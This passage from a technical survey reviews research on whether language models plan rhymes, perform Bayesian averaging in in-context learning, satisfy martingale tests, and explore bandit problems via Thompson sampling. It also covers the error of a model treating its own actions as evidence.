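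*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no such effect in smaller models. Across 8,640 generated lines, no intervention at the line break changed the model's rhyme, although the same interventions worked just before the rhyming word. The study concludes that these models choose the rhyme as they write it. It describes the Claude result as "not recovered" rather than refuted, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger. It suggests that planning may begin above 2.6 billion parameters, which would fit the Qwen3 results but is hard to reconcile with the evidence of planning in models of 1 billion parameters.

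A planned rhyme is a commitment if it already determines how the line will end. The network computes the plan from the lines so far, without needing a hidden random draw, so every continuation from the same line break starts with the same plan. That plan may include more than one rhyme. A probe can succeed even when the network gives most weight to one rhyme and some to several others, as it would if it were averaging over possible endings. An experimenter could distinguish a single choice from a weighted mix by generating many continuations from the same line break at a temperature of one and counting the different rhymes.

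A model also has to keep a planned rhyme for only one line, while a secret word in Hangman has to determine its answers over many turns without appearing in any of them. The forking tests suggest that plain chat models do not keep such a word, even if larger ones can plan the end of a sentence.

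## Whether in-context learning is Bayesian averaging

If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, a language model will usually supply that country's capital. In this process, called *in-context learning*, the model works out a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. The hypotheses here are task rules rather than speakers. Some rules are simple enough that researchers can calculate exactly what an averaging model should predict and compare that with a real model's predictions.

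### Inferring a hidden task

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as a by-product of learning to predict documents. In their theory, every pretraining document has a hidden concept that stays the same from beginning to end. A network can predict the later tokens well only if it infers the concept from the earlier ones. When a prompt lists examples of a task, the network makes the same kind of inference and finds the concept they share. If the examples are independent given the task, the posterior is proportional to a product:

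p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × p(example 1 | task) × … × p(example n | task)

Each example in the prompt multiplies the odds of one task over another, just as each answer multiplied the odds of the careful character over the careless one. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this as the model locating something it learned in pretraining, rather than learning something new from the prompt.

Prompts of this kind don't look much like ordinary documents, because they string together unrelated examples. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works under certain conditions if the documents are generated by hidden Markov models, in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes as the text goes on. They also trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older kind, on synthetic documents. Both learned tasks from prompts.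 As with large models, their answers depended on the order of the examples, and they sometimes did better with no examples than with a few.

Order effects are a problem for the theory, since the product above is the same in any order. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, treats them as deviations of practical learners from an ideal. This reply is fair if the deviations are small, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures them.

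They also leave room for a third view, that language models neither draw a hypothesis nor average over hypotheses with Bayesian weights. A model might instead continue patterns by a rule that takes less computation and whose forecasts often agree with Bayes' rule. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) argues for this view as a warning to social scientists who use models in place of survey respondents. Madden describes a model as a pattern matcher that does not maintain or update a posterior when it receives a new prompt, partly because the model's weights are static. That is weak evidence, because a posterior could exist in the network's internal activity, which changes with every token. The stronger part of the argument relies on experiments by Falck and colleagues, described below.

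### Prompts that mix several tasks

A prompt that mixes examples of more than one task shows directly how a model weighs its hypotheses. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave such prompts to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. One set of prompts mixed addition problems whose answers were written in numerals, English, French or Spanish. Another mixed three tasks on the name of a country: give its capital, give its continent, or write the name in uppercase. Each task had 20 examples, in random order, and the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each task's correct answer to a final question.

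In every set, all three models gave substantial probability to the answers of at least two tasks, but they divided it unevenly. For one addition prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, and GPT-3.5 gave capitals much more probability than the answers to the other two country tasks. Xiong and colleagues interpret their results as support for the Bayesian theory and for the view of a model as a superposition of simulators. They write the output as a sum over tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the prompt. This sum is the posterior predictive.

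Their most revealing experiment used a small network with about 86 million parameters. They trained it on strings of eight different characters. All the examples in a training prompt followed the same rule, such as copying the first character or copying the second. They then tested it on prompts that mixed two of the rules in varying proportions. The network's probabilities followed the mixing ratio. When half the examples came from each rule, it gave each rule's answer a probability of about one half.

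This is hard to reconcile with Bayesian inference over the tasks that the network had seen. In training, every prompt followed a single rule, so a mixed prompt has a likelihood of zero under all of them, and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Suppose instead that the network's inference assigns each example a 1% chance of being wrong, with the seven wrong characters equally likely. An example of one rule is then 693 times as likely under that rule as under the other. If 11 of 20 examples follow the first rule and nine the second, the odds are 693², or about 480,000 to 1, in favor of the first. Even with a 30% chance of error, the odds would be about 267 to 1. A Bayesian forecast would therefore give almost all the probability to whichever rule had more examples, whereas a network that follows the mixing ratio would give the first rule only 55%.

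Matching the ratio looks more like counting votes than applying Bayes' rule. Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer could perform several tasks at once, using a construction that counts votes. It checks which task each example fits, averages the results, and uses the averages as weights. It adds up the evidence from the examples, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it. The two methods agree on prompts with only one task.

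Bayesian averaging is a more plausible explanation for large pretrained models. Web pages contain lists that mix languages or kinds of fact, so a model could have learned the hypothesis that each line's task is random, in unknown proportions. Averaging over those proportions gives forecasts close to the observed ratio. But this does not explain Llama's uneven split. With 20 examples of each task, Llama gives one task 52%, which would require a prior equivalent to about 45 extra examples of that task.

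The network's internal activity also seems to mix the tasks. Researchers can extract a *task vector*, a pattern of activity that encodes the task in a prompt. In Llama-3 8B, the vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that depended on the ratio of the tasks. When Xiong and colleagues inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model gave probability to both tasks' answers, so a blend inside the network can produce a mixture of two definite answers in the output. However, the inserted vectors made irrelevant answers more likely than mixed prompts did.

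Xiong and colleagues write that once the program has drawn the first token of an answer, the model tends to continue with a single task. They call this "generation collapse" but don't measure it. If the first word drawn for 91 + 83 is the Spanish "ciento", the remaining words have to be Spanish too, because no English or French answer begins that way. One-draw sampling, averaging and vote counting all predict this collapse.

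The next sum would be more informative. Suppose the prompt contains 20 examples of each of the four addition tasks, and the model has then answered one sum in Spanish. A vote counter would give Spanish a probability of 21/81, or 26%, on the next sum. A Bayesian who believed that each prompt has a single task would give Spanish nearly all the probability, because the extra example breaks the tie.

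### Coins, measurements and patients

Falck and colleagues tested whether language models have the martingale property, which requires a model's forecast to stay the same on average as the model conditions on its own output. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each prompt listed random data from a known source, and the model continued the list. The researchers compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model given the same data.

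They checked whether the average of the generated items stayed constant along the list, and whether each item was as closely related to distant later items as to the next one. A model that tends to repeat its last coin toss could pass the first check, since heads and tails might still balance, but it would fail the second.

| Data in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed at 30% and 50% |
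| The same | 100 | Failures were much more common |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve centered on −1 | 50 | All the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| 80 patients, described in words, with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

The models thus satisfied the martingale property mainly in short runs of coin tosses. Most models failed the experiments with numbers and patients, even though the continuations there were also short, only half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 passed the test on numbers shown in the table, but under other settings its forecasts also differed from the Bayesian model's.

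Falck and colleagues also tested how fast the models' uncertainty shrinks. As a Bayesian sees more coin tosses, the range of biases it considers plausible narrows at a known rate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

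That conclusion depends on which hypotheses the model might be averaging over. Any program that draws tokens one at a time gives every possible text some probability, so we can always describe it as a Bayesian with a single, very complicated hypothesis. The claim that a model averages over hypotheses is testable only when someone specifies them. Falck and colleagues specify hypotheses under which order carries no information, as is true of real coin tosses. But a language model has also read lists that people made up, and people inventing coin tosses tend to avoid long runs. A model that gave some weight to the hypothesis that a person invented the tosses would fail the second check even if it averaged perfectly. Fifty genuine tosses should make that hypothesis less likely, which weakens this defense, but the test cannot rule it out.

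### Tests on newer models

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which uses a different task. Kim, Lee and colleagues asked the post-trained models Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one text. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers could read the exact probabilities from the network instead of estimating them from samples.

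On one question that Kim and colleagues followed in detail, Llama's average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The coin experiments showed the reverse, with short continuations doing better than long ones. The difference may come from the prompts, since the coin experiments began with 50 observed tosses, while here the model started with no earlier answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first few answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. The drift was smaller when they first inserted five answers that the model had given independently to the plain question.

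The researchers interpret the settled forecast as the model's true belief, which it fails to reach at once. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers used its long run of repeated answers. Inserting the five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The instruction to keep answering had evidently changed the forecasts, and the process could settle on a worse answer than the model's first. A constant average is also necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

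The researchers largely removed the drift by training the network to make its early forecasts match its later ones. The network can therefore learn this consistency, but ordinary training apparently does not produce it. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to written reasoning. A Bayesian's initial confidence in a claim should not predict how that confidence will change after reasoning, and the paper measures whether a model's does.

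Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate the exact Bayesian rules but argue that the violations make forecasts only slightly worse. They measure the extra loss in bits (base-2 logarithms). After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were 0.020 bits worse than the exact Bayesian forecast, and the 14B version's were 0.011 bits worse. With four symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers had mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's forecasts, which keeps a single very low probability from dominating the result.

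Such small gaps are not by themselves evidence for averaging rather than vote counting. For a coin whose bias could be anything, the Bayesian forecast after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is almost the observed frequency when n is 256. Chlon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with short lists, using forecasts averaged over different orders of the data. After a single example from a four-symbol source, a predictor that uses raw frequencies gives the three unseen symbols zero probability. The Qwen models gave them some probability and were much closer to the Bayesian forecast. But they were about as close to a rule that adds one to every count, so they may have learned to count with a sensible correction. The add-one rule is itself the Bayesian forecast for one choice of prior.

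The results are also compatible with the drift Falck and colleagues found. Chlon and colleagues scored forecasts on lists they supplied, whereas the martingale tests let errors build up in the model's own output. Even 0.020 bits per toss adds up to two bits over 100 tosses.

### Small transformers and exact forecasts

Researchers can avoid arguments about a model's hypotheses by training a network from scratch on data from a source they have designed. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) did this with transformers of up to 26 million parameters. They drew new source parameters for each training sequence and never showed them to the network. They then calculated the exact posterior predictive for the same sequences.

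In the simplest case, every coin had either a 20% or an 80% chance of giving a one. After six ones in ten tosses, a forecast based only on the share of ones would put the probability that the next toss is a one at 0.6. Bayesian averaging multiplies the evidence from each toss, which gives odds of 16 to 1 for the 80% coin and a forecast of 0.765. The trained network followed the Bayesian forecast at every length tested. Its total log loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than that of a second network trained on coins of any bias, close to the exactly calculated difference of 2.290 bits.

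A harder source produced sequences from an alphabet of 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values. The table linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, and about 259 million tables were possible. After 1,024 tokens, the exact average over all these tables had an expected loss 0.038 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. For eight-layer transformers, the gap was 0.040 bits. Two-layer transformers, which had less training, had a gap of 0.134 to 0.143 bits and so did no better than a predictor that ignored the hidden pairs.

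In another experiment, each sequence came from one of three families of sources. After four tokens, when the family was still uncertain, the forecasts of four-layer transformers were 0.003 to 0.005 bits worse than the exact average over the families. A network that picked one family at random and forecast from it would generally do worse, because of Jensen's inequality.

The agreement extended to some conditions that were absent from training. Feder and Urbanke relabeled the symbols of one source, which removed the structure the network had learned to expect. In one version, the exact Bayesian predictor, which still assumed the old structure, had an extra loss of 2.299 bits per token, and the transformer had 2.309. They also changed a source in the middle of a sequence. The Bayesian predictor had no hypothesis that allowed for a change, so it adapted slowly, weighing the new tokens against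 all the old ones. The transformer's loss rose and fell in nearly the same way, so a network can match a particular Bayesian predictor even when that predictor's assumptions are wrong and it predicts badly.

Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to read a dataset and produce random samples of the hidden parameters behind it, rather than predict the next item. They compared these samples with those from a slow but reliable statistical method, using a classifier to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it always succeeded. For one family of models on synthetic data, the transformer scored 0.568, while the best of the faster conventional methods scored 0.987. On harder problems, the transformer scored 0.825. Its results got worse as the test data moved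 further from the training data.

This one-draw sampler works, but it depends on two things a language model lacks: the true parameters, given during training, and fresh random numbers as input for each sample. The study shows that a transformer can learn to represent a complicated posterior, but leaves open whether predicting text teaches it to do so.

### Posterior probabilities inside the network

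Feder and Urbanke point out that matching the exact forecast does not prove that a network calculates posterior probabilities. The network could instead learn a shortcut from counts to forecasts. Finding the probabilities in its internal activity would be better evidence.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports such evidence for a small transformer. The researchers trained it on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer who has read part of a sequence gives each state a probability, and these three numbers fix a point in a triangle. Across all possible sequences, the points form a fractal. The researchers looked for this fractal in the residual stream, the activity that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. A linear projection of this activity closely reproduced the fractal, and closer matches went with lower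 loss.

The fractal shows that the network tracked how likely every state was, even when two or three were still plausible. If it had tracked only one state at a time, its activity would have clustered near the three corners of the triangle. This result is the clearest evidence that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can represent a distribution over hypotheses. As with the rhyme probes, though, the network might not use this information. The process was also far simpler than language.

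Chlon and colleagues studied the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model, as it processed lists of zeros and ones. They could read the number of ones and the length of the list from this activity almost perfectly. They then copied the relevant part of the activity from one prompt into a run on another prompt with different counts. This moved the model's forecast 85% to 88% of the way to its forecast for the first prompt, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the model does use the counts. A Bayesian forecast for a coin requires no other data, but vote counting uses the same counts, so the experiment does not show which calculation the model does with them.

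### Why language models may differ

When researchers train small networks on one kind of source, they choose the hypotheses and the prior, draw each sequence independently, and test mostly on sequences drawn the same way. These choices define a Bayesian predictor for the network to approximate. Nobody specifies the hypotheses or the prior for pretraining text. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian forecasts to fail where the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, because there is then no particular Bayesian predictor to approximate.

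This may reconcile Feder and Urbanke's coin results with Xiong and colleagues' results on mixed prompts. Six ones in ten tosses is an ordinary sequence for a network trained on coins with 20% and 80% biases, and the loss penalizes a poor forecast for it. Xiong and colleagues' network was never trained on prompts that mix two copying rules, so the loss did not constrain its answer to them. A network can average correctly on familiar data and count votes on unfamiliar data. Language models often receive unfamiliar prompts, and a list of 50 coin tosses may well be one.

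Even networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction do not satisfy the martingale property exactly. *Position* (2025) found that their forecasts became slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated items and then stabilized. The much larger failures of language models may have additional causes.

One cause is sensitivity to position. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses and found that the order of the tosses had no effect on the forecasts of those without position information. Order slightly affected the forecasts of those with position information, which had a variance between a hundred-millionth and a millionth. For Qwen2.5-7B on a similar task, the variance was about 0.005. The set-ups differed, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference. A language model needs position information, since order matters in nearly all text. When Chlon and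 colleagues reset Qwen's position information for each example, order effects on the coin task fell by a factor of 21, but the model became much worse at a task in which the first example had a special meaning.

Post-training may be another cause. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse on coin tosses than the larger GPT-3, and suggested that instruction tuning may explain the difference.

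Madden concludes that social scientists who simulate a survey should generate each respondent separately and keep earlier simulated answers out of the prompt. Otherwise, the model's drift could look like a change in public opinion. This advice holds whichever cause matters most.

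## Acting on one sampled hypothesis: Thompson sampling

When a model writes alone at a temperature of one, drawing a hypothesis and averaging over hypotheses produce the same distribution of text. The two can differ when the output is an action with a payoff. A system can average each action's predicted payoff over the hypotheses and take the action with the highest average, or it can draw one hypothesis from the posterior and take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The second method is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials.

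### Two slot machines

The standard setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown payout rates and sees only the result from the chosen machine. Playing the machine that looks best earns more now, but trying another may reveal a better one.

Suppose a player knows that machine A pays a dollar 60% of the time. Machine B is new. With probability 0.3 it is a good machine that pays a dollar 90% of the time, and with probability 0.7 it is a poor one that pays a dollar 30% of the time. Its average payoff is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48 dollars. A *greedy* player, who always takes the action with the best average payoff, plays A. Playing A gives no information about B, so the averages never change and the player never tries B.

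A player who uses Thompson sampling repeats four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior. On the first play, it is "B is good" with probability 0.3.
2. Play the machine that would be best if the hypothesis were true, which is B if B is good and A if B is poor.
3. Use the result to update the posterior.
4. Discard the hypothesis and draw again.

The player therefore chooses B first in 30% of cases. If B pays, the probability that it is good rises to 0.27 / 0.48, or 0.56, and the player will probably choose it again. If B doesn't pay, the probability falls to 0.06, and the player will rarely return to it. Over time, the player settles on B if it is good and on A if it is not.

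| Method | Average payoff on the first play | Average payoff per play in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.564 | 0.690 |
| One hypothesis drawn at the start and kept | 0.564 | 0.564 |

Exploration lowers the player's winnings a little at first and raises them later, but only because the player keeps drawing new hypotheses. Someone who draws once and never reconsiders does worse than the greedy player, because he may play a poor machine forever.

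*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses an example to show how the method chooses which actions to explore. One action has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are the probabilities that each is the best. A thousand tries have practically ruled out the second action, but after only five tries the third could still be the best. A greedy method that usually picks the action with the highest estimated success rate, and occasionally picks at random, would try the second action as often as the third.

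The player draws a success *rate*, such as "B pays 90% of the time", not a single outcome, such as "B will pay this time". The tutorial also warns that people often confuse the two.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li tested the method on real advertisements with simulated clicks. They measured *regret*, the shortfall compared with always choosing the best action. Regret was 3.81% for Thompson sampling, 5.00% for the greedy method and 31.95% for random choice. They also tried artificially narrowing the posterior before drawing from it. In their simulations this often lowered regret, but in some runs regret was very large because the player explored too little to discover a mistake.

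### The suitcase lock

Thompson sampling can also ignore an obviously good option. A commenter on *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, a post that recommends the method, imagines a suitcase with a six-digit lock. On each turn, a right guess pays 10, a wrong guess pays 1, and passing pays 9. There are a million combinations, and each is a hypothesis. Whichever one the player draws, the best action under it is to enter that combination and collect 10. Thompson sampling therefore always guesses, for an expected payoff of

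10 × 0.000001 + 1 × 0.999999 = 1.000009

Passing yields nine times as much, but it is not the best action under any single hypothesis, so Thompson sampling never chooses it. A player who averages the payoffs passes immediately.

Wrong guesses rule out combinations, but finding the right one takes about half a million of them on average. Each wrong guess yields 8 less than passing, and knowing the combination yields only 1 more per turn, so guessing breaks even after about 4.5 million turns. The commenter also supposes that a player who passes may still test a combination and learn whether it works. Passing then gives the same information as guessing, with a far better expected payoff.

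The problem depends on how we divide the uncertainty into hypotheses. If we treat "the lock has a random combination" as a single hypothesis, the best action under it is to pass.

The post's argument for Thompson sampling uses the opposite kind of case. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts that an action will get the player eaten by wolves. If that hypothesis has enough probability, a greedy player never takes the action and so never learns that there are no wolves. A player who uses Thompson sampling eventually takes the action and finds out. This is an advantage only if the player can survive being wrong, which would not be possible if the wolves were real and ended the game.

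Thompson sampling also never takes an action just to gain information. Russo and colleagues describe an action that would reveal the answer but isn't the best choice under any hypothesis, so the method never takes it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes an alternative called information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss from an action against the information it should provide. This alternative often does better than Thompson sampling, and sometimes much better.

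### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A language model learns from records of what people did, and many of those people knew things that the records leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model that imitates such people can form false beliefs, even if it predicts their actions perfectly.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

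When the model has to choose, it gives each box a probability of 0.5, draws one at random, and adds the choice to its context. In the records, an opened box always contained the prize, so the model now assigns probability 1 to the box it drew, although the real probability is still 0.5. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice did not depend on the prize's location, so it is not evidence of where the prize is.

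The solution is to treat the model's action as an *intervention*, written do(a). This means updating as though someone had set the action from outside, so that the choice itself reveals nothing about the hidden facts. Let *h* be the hypothesis, *a* the action and *o* the observed result. Ordinary conditioning gives

p(h | a, o) ∝ p(h) p(a | h) p(o | h, a)

and intervention gives

p(h | do(a), o) ∝ p(h) p(o | h, a)

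The second formula omits p(a | h), the probability that the expert would have chosen this action if *h* were true. The model still learns from what it finds in the box, but not from having chosen the box.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When an imitator that treats its own actions as evidence picks arm 3, its odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 6. If arm 3 then fails to pay, the odds fall by a factor of 3. They are still twice what they were before the pick, so each losing try makes the imitator more confident in the arm it tried.

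In one simulated run, the imitator chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times and was not the best. In another of the three runs, it also settled mostly on a wrong arm. When the researchers treated past actions as interventions, the best arm was found in all three runs and chosen in 14 of the 15 final rounds (the last five of each run).

The error does not contradict the equivalence between one-draw sampling and averaging, which requires a model to use its own words as evidence. In the example of the careful and careless characters, the speaker exists only in the generated text, so if the answers suggest a careless speaker, the model can continue as one. But the prize has a location outside the text. If the model also wrote the result of opening the box, it would write that the prize was there, and the text would match the expert's records. The error arises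 only when the result comes from the world or another person.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, turned this correction into a general method. They assume that a designer has a suitable expert for each environment a system might face, but doesn't know which environment is the real one. Under their *Bayesian control rule*, the system gives each expert a weight, draws one at random according to the weights, and takes the action that expert would take. It changes the weights only when it observes a result, according to how well each expert's environment predicted that result.

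The probability of the next action is therefore

p(a) = Σₕ p(a | h) p(h | do(past actions), past observations)

This is a posterior predictive for actions, so drawing from it is equivalent to drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and then an action from that hypothesis's expert. If each expert always takes the best action for its environment, the result is Thompson sampling. In the two-slot-machine example, the experts' average recommendation is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so a system that draws from it explores by sometimes choosing B. A system that instead averages the predicted *payoffs* and takes the best action chooses A every time. Whether a system that averages explores therefore depends on what it averages and whether it then draws an action or takes the best one.

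The rule doesn't always find the right expert. Ortega and Braun describe two environments that differ only in a region that takes several steps to reach. If the system draws a new expert at every step, it may never follow one plan long enough to reach that region and tell the environments apart. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, a related method for tasks with many steps, keeps each hypothesis for a whole attempt at the task and draws again only before the next attempt. Committing temporarily to one hypothesis can therefore be useful, provided the system later reconsiders it.

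Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. In their account, the chatbot treats its own sentence as though someone who knew the menu had written it. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation is informative and large when it doesn't settle the facts.

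They also explain why more text of the same kind would not solve the problem. Someone has to show the model what an expert would do after the model's *own* action, and a fixed set of records cannot show this. They propose training in which the model acts, its action goes into the context, and the loss measures how well it had predicted the expert's action. Reinforcement learning might also reduce the error, because training then includes the consequences of the model's own choices, but they did not test this on language models in the 2021 paper.

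### Training a network on the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) found a way to get Thompson sampling by training a network on ordinary prediction. Each training example for their network, the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT), begins with a randomly chosen task, such as a new bandit. The network receives a record of actions and rewards from that task, which may come from random play, and is trained to predict the task's best action. The researchers can supply the best action because they created the task, so the network doesn't have to learn how to explore.

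The logarithmic loss leads the network toward the average over all the tasks that fit the record:

p(best action is a | record) = Σₕ p(a is best | h) p(h | record)

This is the probability that action *a* is the best one, which is also how often Thompson sampling would choose it. For the two slot machines, a perfect network would output 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Drawing an action from these probabilities is therefore Thompson sampling, even though the network averages over hypotheses and never draws one. If the program always took the most probable action, it would play A and learn nothing. So Lee and colleagues drew actions at random from the network's probabilities when it had to explore, and took the most probable action when it had to choose from a fixed record.

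The method avoids mistaking actions for evidence because whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions saw only the earlier results, never the hidden task. Past actions therefore give no evidence about the task beyond their results, and conditioning on them is the same as treating them as interventions. Records from an expert who knew the task would break this condition. When Lee and colleagues mixed in such records, the resulting network behaved differently when choosing from a fixed record, acting much like a cautious method that avoids actions with little evidence in their favor.

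In five-armed bandits, the DPT matched Thompson sampling and another standard exploration method over 500 rounds. In one set of bandits, the arms' payoffs were related, but the method that produced the training records treated each arm separately. The DPT learned to use the relationship and did much better than that method.

Lee and colleagues proved that a DPT that fits its training distribution perfectly behaves exactly like posterior sampling. For tasks with several steps, the proof requires a small change to the training, in which the network is also given the best actions at earlier steps of the current attempt. This keeps its later actions consistent with the same hypothesis, much as a language model's earlier words keep its later words consistent with one character.

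### Testing whether the networks really sample from a posterior

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether this holds for networks trained in practice. They derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet under their assumptions about rewards:

- **Sufficient-statistic invariance.** Two records that carry the same evidence must lead to the same action probabilities. In a simple bandit, the evidence consists of how often the player tried each arm and the total reward from it.
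- **The martingale property.** Here it applies to the action probabilities, and the network generates both the actions and the rewards in the continuations.

They used three kinds of bandit. In the first, rewards were noisy numbers; in the second, each arm either gave a reward or didn't; in the third, ten arms shared hidden parameters. To test the first condition, they took 5,000 records at each length and sorted each one by reward, or replaced its rewards with others that had the same total for each arm.

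The original DPT cannot predict rewards, so it can't generate its own records for the second test. Chen and colleagues therefore added two variants.

| Network | What it learns to predict | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | The best action | Failed all | Not possible |
| DPT′ | The best action and its reward | Failed all | Failed all |
| GDPT | The next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling | Failed all | Failed all but two |

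The evidence for the failures was strong. The original DPT's weakest result had a p-value of about 0.0002, meaning that if the condition held on average, an average difference at least that large would arise by chance in about 2 of every 10,000 tests. GDPT's two exceptions had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, above the threshold of 0.05. Versions of DPT and DPT′ redesigned to ignore the order of the record passed the sorting test, but both still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

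GDPT nevertheless played the first kind of bandit almost as well as Thompson sampling, even though its action probabilities differed. Good exploration therefore does not prove that a network samples from a posterior.

The p-values show that the networks depart from exact posterior sampling, but they don't measure by how much. With 5,000 records, even a very small departure can produce a low p-value. In the first kind of bandit, the replaced rewards also varied almost twice as much around each arm's average as the rewards in training did. An ideal sampler given the true amount of noise would ignore the extra variation, but the networks were never trained to.

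The martingale result for DPT′ is harder to interpret because this network learns the rewards of *best* actions. When it generates a record, it predicts rewards as though the action it drew were the best. In the slot machine example, an ideal version would predict that B pays 90% of the time whenever it drew B, and its probability of choosing B would rise on average from 0.30 to 0.36 after one generated play. So even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail the test. GDPT learns from the actual sequence of actions and rewards, so its failures are better evidence. All three networks were also tiny, with four layers, and learned only bandits.

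### How general language models explore

Most language models have no such specialized training, and studies from 2025 and 2026 generally find that they explore too little. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often commit early to worse arms unless they are prompted to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes how models trained on bandits are biased toward the option that appears best. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that associations with word meanings also bias exploration.

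Training a model to complete tasks can make the problem worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore environments without giving them a task, and measured what share of predefined checkpoints they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, and 18.8% after reinforcement learning focused on completing tasks.

Models' stated intentions are a poor guide to what they do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. But the strength of this intention did not correlate with two measures of how new or unusual their choices were, and correlated only weakly with a third. When the researchers gave the models a tool that estimates uncertainty, all three correlations became positive.

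*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) instead has language models carry out posterior sampling explicitly. One model call summarizes what is known and what is still uncertain about the task, a second draws a plausible hypothesis from that summary, and a third acts as if the hypothesis were true. After each attempt, the first call is repeated to update the summary. The prompts contain no instruction to explore, yet the system explored more effectively than other language model agents in Wordle and in guessing a three-digit code.

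However, the sampling itself was unreliable. In a five-armed bandit, GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 often produced a hypothesis that favored whichever arm had succeeded most so far. Raising the temperature to 1.2 brought its choices closer to Thompson sampling. Post-training may have sharpened the model's probabilities, which would have the same effect as drawing from a narrowed posterior. In another task, which required swimming upstream to reach a large reward, the system failed with GPT-4o, but with the reasoning model o1-mini it did about as well as conventional posterior sampling. On a longer river, it again had trouble planning.

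A model can act greedily without having settled on one hypothesis. It would also keep choosing the apparent best action if it averaged predicted payoffs, if its probabilities were sharpened, or if it treated its own past choices as an expert's. To distinguish the last explanation from the others, experimenters could give the model two records with the same actions and results, one saying that a random number generator chose the actions and the other saying that an expert did. If the model's own choices influence it as much as the expert's, and more than the random ones, it is probably mistaking its actions for evidence.

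## What each view implies for the stability of a persona

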